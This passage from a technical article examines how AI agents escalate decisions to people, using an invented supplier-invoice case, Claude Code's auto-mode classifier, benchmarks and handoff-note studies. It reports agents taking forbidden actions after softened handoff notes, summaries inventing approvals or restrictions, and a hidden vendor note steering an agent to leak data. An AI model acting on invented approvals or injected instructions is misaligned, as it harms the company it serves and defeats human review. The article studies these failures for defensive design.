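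Even so, the classifier did far better than the testers. It blocked 800 commands that they approved and allowed only 6 that they refused. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

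### Three refusals in a row

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent normally receives the reason and looks for a safer route without involving a person. This limits the disruption from false alarms, which at a rate of 0.4% would occur about twice in a run of 500 harmless actions.

Claude Code's auto mode pauses when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user for permission, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either threshold.

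In March, Claude Code would end a run with no person present once it reached a threshold. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, unless the operator has connected a tool that can answer permission requests. A few wrong refusals no longer end a long job, but an agent that keeps trying to do something forbidden can also reach the threshold and carry on without the case going to anyone for review.

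Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in Auto mode on every plan. This mode encourages the agent to continue without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Unattended runs start in Manual mode unless the operator chooses otherwise, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval if no rule or program can approve it.

### Interruptions and questions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy describes how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. It draws on about 500,000 interactive sessions, which Claude again classified.

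Experienced users more often let Claude Code run without manual approval, but they also interrupted it more. The share of sessions with no manual approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action beforehand. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

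Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Only 11% of stops were requests for approval.

In customers' own agents, by contrast, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because checking every step becomes impractical as steps multiply. The two findings together suggest that agents' own questions matter most on complex work, where people check the smallest share of steps. The study can't show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

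### Four kinds of trigger

An agent can stop because a fixed rule applies, it is unsure, it keeps failing, or it has used up its budget. Each trigger misses cases that another would catch.

A fixed rule is predictable, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A €10,000 limit would stop the €18,400 payment for INV-42 but allow two payments of €9,200. Claude Code's ask and deny rules have a similar weakness because they match a command as written. When the Code Mode feature is on, the agent can run commands in forms the rules don't match. A rule can also apply too often, and then people stop reading the requests it triggers, as they did with the permission prompts.

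An agent that escalates when it is unsure has to notice that information is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 programming and database tasks. They chose tasks that leading models could already solve, then removed or obscured three to five facts in each. One database task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which supplies a missing fact only in reply to a question about that specific fact. Most of the gaps appear only after the agent has started work, and it has to fill all of them to solve the task.

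The benchmark also penalises an agent that asks about everything. Its Ask-F1 score combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of gaps the agent resolved. An agent that asked 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, and resolved 80% of the gaps would score 14.5%.

In April 2026, the four models tested on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* solved 75–89% of the tasks with full information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Newer models do much better. On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard showed 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 77.33 for Claude Fable 5.2, apparently as percentages of tasks solved. Changes in the testing may account for some of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 24% in the original study but has 38.33 on the leaderboard. The benchmark also counts a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds, while an agent that pays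 invoices gets one attempt at each payment.

Results also depend on the software around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) found that coding agents rarely used their built-in tools for asking questions. Stronger instructions to ask raised the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 7% to 53%. Similar tuning raised Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Both agents ran on models that have since been replaced, but a company would still need to test the exact combination of model and software it plans to use. Even an agent that does well on HiL-Bench might pay INV-42, because the supplier record contains an account number and nothing appears to be missing.

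Repeated failure is easier to detect from outside the agent. Auto mode uses a simple check, with limits of three and 20 refusals. More elaborate checks look for signs of a stall, such as a repeated step. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained stall detector called StepWise with its own method, which checks whether the agent's current state resembles the agent's past failures. In the experiments, a small model operates a computer through its screen and hands over to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, rather than to a person.

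LEASH first runs the small model on practice tasks and records its hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it produces each action. It labels each state by whether that part of the task succeeded. During real work, it gives each new state *h* a score:

*u*(*h*) = *D*²<sub>pass</sub>(*h*) − *D*²<sub>fail</sub>(*h*)

*D*<sub>pass</sub> is the distance from *h* to the average successful state, and *D*<sub>fail</sub> is the distance to the average failed one. A high score means the state lies closer to past failures. The first action to score above a threshold triggers the handoff, and the stronger model receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps.

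On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, one small model working alone succeeded on 42.4% of tasks. With StepWise, 49.6% of tasks were handed to a stronger model and the success rate rose to 58.4%. With LEASH, 45.4% were handed over and the success rate was 67.2%. LEASH also screens tasks before work begins and monitors the stronger model after the handoff, so its gain doesn't come only from scoring the risk of individual actions. That score is weak by itself. Given one failing step and one successful step, it ranked the failing one as riskier only 61% of the time for one model and 58% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

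Stall detection has two further problems for a payment agent. LEASH hands over after the suspicious action, which is soon enough for a wrong click but may be too late for a bank transfer. The agent also may not stall when it makes a fraudulent payment. If it pays INV-42 into a fraudster's account, the transfer will probably succeed at the first attempt.

A budget trigger stops the agent after a set number of steps, tokens or euros, and HEM has three trigger classes for this. It limits waste but is a poor measure of danger, since a disastrous payment may take only a few steps. It can also stop the agent after it sends a payment but before it records it. Stopping can lose information too. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205* list a fix for a bug that lost messages users sent during a run that then reached its turn limit. In an invoice system, a message lost this way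 could be an instruction not to pay INV-42.

### When a review is worth its cost

None of these triggers depends on how the cost of a mistake compares with the cost of asking. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that an agent with accurate estimates minimizes expected cost by escalating whenever the chance of error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of a person's time. This result assumes the person's answer is correct. Reviewers miss things, so the rule also needs a term for reviewer error.

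Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a review, the company still bears the errors the reviewer misses, and it pays for the review, so the expected cost is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*. The review is cheaper when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

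*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives an equivalent condition for the last step of a task that a junior agent can pass to a senior one. The junior agent escalates when the senior's advantage in reliability, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of escalating.

Suppose 2% of the agent's payments are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and a review costs €15. A review breaks even when the potential loss is €15 / (0.02 × 0.8), or about €940. If the whole amount is at risk, reviewing INV-42 saves an expected €294 and costs €15, so the agent should escalate. For a €200 invoice, the expected saving is only €3.20, so the agent should pay without asking.

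The 2% is an average over all invoices. If 20% of payments to newly changed accounts were wrong, the break-even loss for those payments would fall to about €94, and the agent should escalate even the €200 invoice. The company would do better to estimate *p* separately for changed accounts.

The result is just as sensitive to *d*. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the break-even loss would be about €5,500. At their 5% rate after 50 prompts, it would be €15,000, and reviewing INV-42 would barely pay for itself. A finance manager who phones the supplier should catch far more than a tester clicking through commands. But if the agent escalates more invoices, the manager may spend less time on each, which would lower *d* and make every review worth less. The cost *c* rises when reviewers are scarce, and it should include the cost of delays and of valid payments that the reviewer wrongly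 blocks.

A reviewer's value depends on how well they judge the cases the agent escalates. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) studied sequences of language models in which a cheap model passes difficult questions to a more expensive one. Passing a question on helps only if the first model is wrong and the next is right. If the question is too hard for both, the company pays for a second wrong answer. Anthropic's tester study shows a similar overlap. The testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. A forged letter good enough to fool the agent may fool the clerk too, unless the clerk has another source of information, such as a phone number the company recorded before the change.

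Bouchard also shows how to divide a limited budget among several triggers. At the best settings, the last euro spent at each threshold buys the same improvement. For example, say each review costs €15, and the last invoice escalated for its size saves an expected €20, while the last one escalated for a changed account saves €60. If the company can't afford more reviews, it should escalate fewer invoices for size and more for changed accounts.

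Adding a second escalation step helped little in his experiments. Two-model sequences improved accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model for the same budget, but allowing more than two models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. He tested only models, and a finance manager may know things a clerk doesn't. Still, a company that sends every doubtful invoice to a clerk and then to a manager should check how many of the clerk's missed errors the manager catches.

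### Poor estimates and fixed limits

The break-even rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that among payments the agent rates as 2% likely to be wrong, about 2% are. Suppose the true chance of error for INV-42 is 2%, but the agent estimates 0.1%. The rule then gives a break-even loss of €18,750, so the agent pays €18,400 without asking. An agent that overestimates *p* would send the manager many harmless invoices.

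DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises as a consistent bias in the estimate grows in either direction. They also tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's estimate was 80% overall, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one situation and 27 points too high in another. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a company would have to check this separately for each type of case.

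The arithmetic is easier to fix than the estimate of *p*. After training on worked examples, one small model made the right choice almost every time when it was told how accurate its predictions were. Without that information, its score fell to about 84%, and it made up accuracy figures to use in the calculation. For invoices, the company could take *p* from its own records of past payments instead of asking the agent. Fraud is rare, though, so those records may contain few examples of it. The company couldn't use LEASH's score as *p* instead, because the score ranks states by risk without giving a probability of error.

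A fixed limit doesn't depend on *p*, so it still works when the agent is confidently wrong. That matters most with fraud, because a skilled fraudster tries to make the false invoice look ordinary. The limit also determines whether the agent has permission to pay, which even a perfect estimate can't do.

A limit on an agent has to be kept where the agent can't lose or reinterpret it. In auto mode, a user can write "don't push", and the classifier will block attempts to upload code. But the classifier gets that instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

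## Experiments on what handoff notes lose

An agent can also lose a limit when it hands off its work, because whoever takes over usually reads a note about the work (in an escalation, the context packet) instead of its full history. Researchers have mostly studied these notes by having one language model take over from another, which lets them repeat the same handoff thousands of times, and there is much less evidence about handoffs involving people.

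### When a ban becomes a caveat

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ban survives a handoff. They invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, in which an unresolved obstacle ruled out the obvious action. One model, the reviewer, had the full record and identified the obstacle. A second model, the generator, wrote the handoff note. A third, the executor, used the note and the task description to choose an action, without access to the company's policy.

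In one task, the company wanted to send a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. The reviewer found that the required security approval was missing. The generator mentioned this in the note but described the approval as a formality that should not delay the summary. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

The reviewer correctly identified the obstacle in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. Sun and colleagues varied how the generator wrote the note, often adding a pressure common in office work.

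| How the generator handled the obstacle | Notes that weakened or lost it | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarised it over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
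| Cited a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

These rates don't show how often notes fail in an ordinary company, because the pressures were part of the design. The executor also had instructions to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats, so it had little chance of correcting a softened ban. Across all conditions, one model configuration chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of its runs, while GPT-5.4-mini never did, even though 22.7% of its notes had weakened the obstacle.

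Sun and colleagues tested ways to repair damaged handoff notes by giving 64 of them to two executors. Without repairs, the executors recognised the obstacle in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. The repaired notes stated that the action must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it and what the agent may do instead. With all four facts, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero.

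The four facts were not equally useful. In a related test with newly written notes, executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of runs when the notes were not repaired. Adding only the unmet condition reduced that figure to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop reduced it to zero. If an invoice agent writes in its packet only that nobody has verified the new account for INV-42, a second agent might still pay, so the invoice agent also has to write that the payment must wait.

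Sun and colleagues also left the notes damaged but told the executor to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. Such a check can therefore catch much of what a bad note would let through, which supports having a controller like HEM's. But the note stays wrong, and the next reader may not have the same check.

### Approvals that nobody gave

A note can also contain permissions or restrictions that were never in the record. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for these in the summaries that agents write and then work from when software such as Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Chu cites a case OpenAI reported from its own training runs, in which an agent followed restrictions it had invented in an earlier summary.

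Chu gave two small open-weight models record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, and compared their summaries with a ledger of what each task permitted. In one set of new runs, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained an unsupported restriction. False approvals were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. Two AI readers judged only the summaries that a simple rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

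In one run, a colleague approved a name change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the agent's summary still listed the approval. Chu restarted the agent from that summary four times, and it made the change in two of those runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent didn't make the change in any of four runs. Across 120 such runs, replacing false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. The effect was smaller in a later set, where unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 out of 48.

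Chu traced 42 false approvals to their origins. Eighteen followed a withdrawn approval, and 21 followed a comment from someone with no authority to approve, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval". An invoice agent could make the same mistake if a clerk wrote that a supplier's new account looked fine. The software should therefore copy the approval status from the system that records approvals, and the agent shouldn't also describe it in its own words. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary and added the correct permissions below it, the correction only partly worked.

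Unsupported restrictions were easier to reduce. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' instructions with one that explained where approval requirements come from. On tasks not used to develop the fix, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. Requests for necessary approvals stayed at about the same level.

### Handing over the whole transcript

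A company could avoid bad summaries by passing on everything. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested this on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. They used a cheap and an expensive model from each of two companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol from OpenAI. One model started each task and the other took over partway through, at one of seven points. The study covered 58,000 runs.

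The successor always kept the files its predecessor had edited. For history, it received the full transcript, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself from the transcript, or nothing. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The first two result columns cover escalations to the expensive model, and the last two cover handoffs to the cheap one.

| What the successor received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
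|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the incoming model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| No history | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| *Cheap model alone* | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
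| *Expensive model alone* | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

Each column includes only tasks the first model was still working on at the switch, so the results for a model working alone vary between columns.

The expensive models solved more tasks without the cheap model's transcript than with it. A long record of wrong turns may have drawn them into the same mistakes. The transcript also made each of Opus's steps 2.2 times as expensive as with the outgoing model's summary. The cheap models did worse without the expensive model's transcript, and with no history Haiku needed 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as with a summary. The evidence is weaker on whether no history is better than a summary. Opus scored 0.6 points higher with no history than with the outgoing model's summary, which is well within the margin of error, though Sol's lead of almost 11 points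 is not.

For the Claude pair, abandoning Haiku's work and starting Opus from the beginning would have been better still. That would have cost $0.90 per task, including Haiku's wasted effort, and solved 79.2% of the tasks. A company whose agent pays invoices often can't restart, because restarting doesn't undo payments already sent.

The good results with no history also depend on the kind of work. A coding model can inspect the edited files, but the invoice for INV-42 doesn't show that the agent has already drafted a transfer. In web research, evidence builds up in the transcript as the agent searches. When Sol took over research tasks from Luna with a full transcript, it closed 95.8% of the quality gap between them, compared with 36% on the coding tasks. INV-42 is closer to the research tasks, because the agent found the change of bank details through its tools, and an owner without the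 history would have to look for it again.

### What a successor has to rediscover

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effort a successor spends rediscovering what its predecessor already knew. They interrupted a Qwen coding agent on 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at up to three points in each: after its first code edit, after its first test result and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 handoffs. At each one, a Qwen, a Gemma and a Devstral model took over with either the edited files alone or the files plus a transcript, a free-form summary or structured notes.

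With only the files, the Qwen successor needed a median of 99 events, counting each action and each result separately. It needed 41 with the transcript, 53 with the summary and 55 with the structured notes. Across the three successors, the added context cut the number of events by 20–59%. The added context had less effect on how many tasks they solved. Qwen solved 46.4% of the tasks with the files alone and 50.8–52.5% with added context, and only the transcript's advantage was statistically significant. Devstral, the weakest of the three with files alone, improved from 34.3% to between 43.6% and 49.2%.

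The transcript saved the most steps but was also the longest. The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with a transcript, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note. A model can process 87,000 characters in seconds, but a finance manager would need about an hour to read them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ganz and colleagues, who found that a transcript could make a successor perform worse. The results probably differ because Ganz and colleagues escalated to much stronger models, which could do better by rethinking the problem, while KC and Budathoki's successors had more to gain from work already done. A finance manager doesn't quite match either kind of successor, since the manager may know far more about the supplier than the agent does but nothing about what the agent did that morning.

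Neither kind of note was reliably better. In one task, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the unfinished repair. In another, the successor with structured notes failed while those with the transcript and the summary succeeded, because the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed. Fixed fields preserve the facts their designer expected to matter, but an unusual fact may have no field. Hospitals also accept some rigidity when they hand over patients in a fixed format such as I-PASS.

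A packet can combine the three forms. Fields hold the facts that every case needs, a short free-text entry covers anything unusual, and a link leads to the full transcript for anyone who needs to check it. In KC and Budathoki's structured notes, software filled in the changed files and the latest test result from the logs, and the model wrote the parts that required judgement, such as what remained uncertain. The successor had instructions to verify important claims against the files.

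### How people decide

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people decide real or simulated cases from agent-written packets, with and without the agent's recommendation. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a packet containing the full log, the original request, partial results, the task's state and a summary of the agent's reasoning. But the prototype made only three handoffs in 517 runs, and Xu didn't measure anyone's decisions. Research on approval screens and on medical advice gives some indirect evidence.

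*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers were asked to approve or deny agents' requests. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an external auditor only the totals from a set of supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

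Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
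| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The last screen added a sentence explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked it to the recorded steps. That may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the last screen did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The new layout made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, with volunteers approving 7 of 30 such requests on each screen.

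A finance manager would probably do worse than these volunteers, because fraud is rare, while half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe. The facts on the screens also came from a trusted recorder of the agent's actions. People might approve more unsafe requests if they had only the agent's own account, which could leave out the crucial step.

None of the screens included a recommendation. The nearest evidence on the effect of including one comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The study focused on conditions that a diagnostic model had mostly got wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw the model's predictions.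 The wrong predictions made them both overtreat and undertreat.

Hiding the bad predictions only partly solved the problem. Clinicians who instead saw a message that the model "defers to you" were right 55% of the time. They failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. An owner could likewise see a blank recommendation for INV-42 and assume that the agent had found nothing wrong. The packet should state that the agent has not established whether the account is genuine.

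In a randomised experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. Approving INV-42 takes one click, while checking it means finding an old phone number and calling the supplier. A recommendation to approve would push the manager towards the easier choice. Roitman advises labelling the agent's proposal as a suggestion, but none of these experiments tested whether such a label weakens the proposal's influence. Until someone tests this, it seems safer for the agent to suggest which check to make and leave the verdict to the owner.

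### Facts that need their own fields

The experiments and the nature of the work suggest that five facts are too important to leave to a summary, because the recipient may act wrongly if any of them is missing or vague.

- **The decision requested.** In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, forbidden actions were most common when the generator left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out. A separate field forces the agent to state what the owner has to decide.
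- **Forbidden actions.** This field lists what nobody may do until the owner decides, and what the agent may do in the meantime. It corresponds to the instruction to stop, which eliminated forbidden actions even when Sun and colleagues added nothing else.
- **The missing approval and who can give it.** Adding only the responsible authority cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 21.9%. Chu's false approvals are the reason to fill this field from the approval system.
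- **Effects already made.** A drafted transfer doesn't show on the invoice, and HEM's request has no required field for it. The software should list each effect as done, pending or unconfirmed.
- **Evidence with sources.** The owner needs to know which facts come from a record and which from the agent's interpretation. Where the evidence is missing, the packet should make the gap visible, as Hossain and colleagues' design does.

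Sun and colleagues tested the second and third of these fields directly, but with models as the readers. None of these studies tested the first or fourth separately, so the main reason to include them is that they contain information the owner couldn't otherwise get.

### Two packets for INV-42

An agent left to write its own packet might produce this:

> INV-42 (€18,400) is ready for payment and matches the purchase order. The supplier recently updated its bank details. The invoice still needs your approval because it is over the usual limit. It is due tomorrow, and we have paid this supplier many times without problems. I recommend approving it.

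Every statement in the note could be true, but it makes the approval sound like a formality. The deadline and the supplier's good record encourage the manager to pay, much like the pressures in Sun and colleagues' experiment. The note covers the changed account, the reason for concern, in one short sentence with no account numbers. The manager can't tell who changed the details, whether a transfer is already waiting at the bank or what "approving" would cover.

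A better packet for the same invoice, with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision requested | Is the new bank account genuine? If so, approve or refuse payment of €18,400 to it. If not, end the run and report suspected fraud. |
| Forbidden until decided | Do not pay INV-42 to either account or submit the drafted transfer. The agent may continue with other suppliers' invoices. |
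| Missing approval | Payment over €10,000. Only the finance manager can approve it. Approval system, Thursday 10:42: no approval on record. |
| Check to make | Call the supplier on the number in the signed contract. Do not use a number from the invoice or the changed record. |
| Effects already made | Transfer T-981 to the new account: drafted, not submitted (bank, Thursday 10:41). Payments sent for this invoice: none (bank and payment ledger, Thursday 10:41). |
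| Evidence | Old account ends in 4471 (payment ledger). New account ends in 9026 (supplier record, changed on Wednesday at 16:05 by a purchasing clerk). The amount matches the purchase order. |
| Not known | Who asked for the change. The agent found no letter, email or call record. |
| Agent's suggestion | Make the call before deciding. The agent has not established whether the account is genuine. |

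The manager can read this in a minute or two and follow a link to the full log if something looks odd. Software can fill in the approval, the effects and most of the evidence directly from the company's systems and the bank. The forbidden actions and the phone check can come from the contract, which the company wrote before the agent ran. The agent then only has to write what it doesn't know and what it suggests.

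The packet includes times because some entries go out of date while it waits. The software should look up the bank's records again before displaying the packet, and once more before acting on the manager's answer.

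## How LangGraph saves and reloads a paused agent

If the finance manager doesn't answer about INV-42 until Monday, the agent needs a saved state to continue from. HEM leaves saving that state to other software. LangGraph, a widely used open-source framework for building agents, writes a checkpoint to a database when the agent pauses and loads it when the answer arrives.

### From question to answer

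A LangGraph agent is a graph of nodes. Each node is a function that does one piece of work, such as reading an invoice, calling the model or making a payment. Every node can read and update a shared set of values called the state.

LangChain's *Interrupts*, a guide from the company behind LangGraph, explains how a node pauses for a person. For INV-42, the steps would be:

1. The application starts the agent with a thread identifier, such as "invoice-42".
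2. A node calls `interrupt()` with a payload, the information meant for the person. This could be the whole context packet.
3. LangGraph stops the node, writes the state to a store under the thread identifier and returns the payload to the application.
4. The application shows the payload to the manager. The process can now end.
5. On Monday, the application calls the graph again with the same thread identifier and the manager's answer. LangGraph loads the checkpoint, and `interrupt()` returns the answer to the node.

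The checkpoint lasts only as long as the store that holds it. Many of LangChain's examples keep checkpoints in memory, which is fine for experiments, but the checkpoints are lost when the process ends. For production, the Python edition of LangChain's *Checkpointers* recommends a database such as Postgres.

The application also has to resume the agent correctly. If it uses a new thread identifier, the agent starts with an empty state. If it uses the old identifier but sends an ordinary new input, LangGraph keeps the saved state and restarts from the first node, as the JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains. Either mistake could make the agent process INV-42 from the beginning.

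LangGraph doesn't assign the question an owner or a deadline, and the agent waits indefinitely. The application therefore has to find the manager, check that the answer comes from them, and apply the timeout rule. A scheduled job could, for example, resume the thread on Friday with the answer "nobody replied". In recent versions, the developer can specify the form of the answer, such as a yes or no with an optional note, and LangGraph rejects an answer that doesn't fit.

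### Paying INV-42 twice

When the answer arrives, LangGraph doesn't continue from the line where the node stopped. It runs the whole node again from the beginning, and this time `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of pausing. Any side effect placed before the interrupt therefore happens twice. In this pseudocode, a developer has made the agent pay first and ask afterwards:

```python
def handle_invoice(state):
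    bank.pay("INV-42", 18400, state["account"])
    answer = interrupt("INV-42 went to a new account. Is it genuine?")
    return {"account_genuine": answer}
```

On Thursday, the node pays €18,400 and pauses. On Monday, the manager answers and LangGraph starts the node again. The node pays another €18,400 before it reads the answer, so the second payment goes out even if the answer is "no".

Paying before asking was already a mistake in this node, but less obvious side effects can be repeated too. LangChain gives the example of a node that creates an audit record before the interrupt and so creates another each time it resumes. The same problem can arise in LlamaIndex, another agent framework, which tells developers that a step in progress when they saved the state will run again from the beginning.

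The corrected version asks first:

```python
def handle_invoice(state):
    approved = interrupt("Pay €18,400 for INV-42 to "
                         + state["account"] + "?")
    if not approved:
        return {"status": "refused"}
    receipt = bank.pay("INV-42", 18400, state["account"],
                       idempotency_key="INV-42-payment-1")
    return {"status": "paid", "receipt": receipt}
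```

The node now reaches the payment only after the manager has approved it. But if the process crashes after the bank accepts the payment and before LangGraph saves the receipt, the node will send the payment again when the application restarts the run. Rearranging the code can't prevent this, because the bank and the checkpoint store are separate systems and one can record the payment without the other.

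The last argument in the payment call deals with this case. It is an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request harmless. *Activity Definition*, from the makers of Temporal, another workflow system, describes how payment services use one. The service checks its database for an earlier request with the same key. If it finds one, it ignores the duplicate. Otherwise, it records the key and makes the payment. This only works if the bank supports it, so the company should check that its bank accepts such keys and how long it keeps them. Alipay+'s *Idempotency* sets no time limit, but a bank that deleted keys after a day could pay again if the agent restarted on the third day.

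The key must be the same on every retry. A random key would change when the node ran again, and the bank would treat the repeat as a new payment. Temporal suggests combining the identifiers of the run and the step, which stay the same across retries. That wouldn't stop a second run of the agent from paying the same invoice, so a key based on the invoice number is safer here. The "1" at the end lets the company make a deliberate second attempt if the first payment bounces. No key prevents a duplicate payment if somebody also pays the invoice by hand through the bank's website.

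If the bank doesn't accept keys, the agent can ask it before paying whether INV-42 has already gone through. This is weaker, since two processes that ask at once could both find nothing and both pay. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers another option in its own workflow software, which records that a step has started before running it. If the step is interrupted, the software raises an error instead of running it again. With automatic retries also switched off, the agent makes at most one attempt. The invoice may go unpaid, but a person can then ask the bank what happened.

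A node can also fail to pause. LangGraph stops a node by raising an exception, the signal a program normally uses to report an error. If the code around the call to `interrupt()` catches every exception, it catches this one too. If it then logs the supposed error and carries on, the node could pay INV-42 without anyone's approval.

### An old answer to a new question

Running the node again can change what the manager's answer applies to. Suppose the node looks up the supplier's bank account just before it asks for approval. On Thursday it finds the account ending in 9026 and shows it to the manager. Over the weekend, somebody changes the supplier record again. When the manager approves on Monday, the node starts over and looks up the account again. The approval meant for 9026 then releases €18,400 to an account the manager has never seen.

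The corrected code avoids this by reading the account from the state, where an earlier node put it, so the checkpoint preserves the account the manager saw. The agent should still compare that account with the current supplier record before paying, and ask the manager again if they differ.

A node that asks several questions has a related problem, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose the node fetches the list of open invoices and asks about each in turn, starting with INV-42. If a colleague pays INV-42 by hand over the weekend, INV-43 will be first on Monday's list and will receive the approval meant for INV-42. LangChain advises against asking questions in a loop over a list that may change. Developers can instead have the node ask one question per run and let the graph return to it for the next invoice.

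### What a checkpoint must contain

LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each step of the graph. Each checkpoint contains the values in the state, the nodes due to run next, any unanswered questions, the time it was saved, and a link to the previous checkpoint. LangGraph saves only the values that the developer's nodes put into the state, so a checkpoint can load perfectly and still lack something important.

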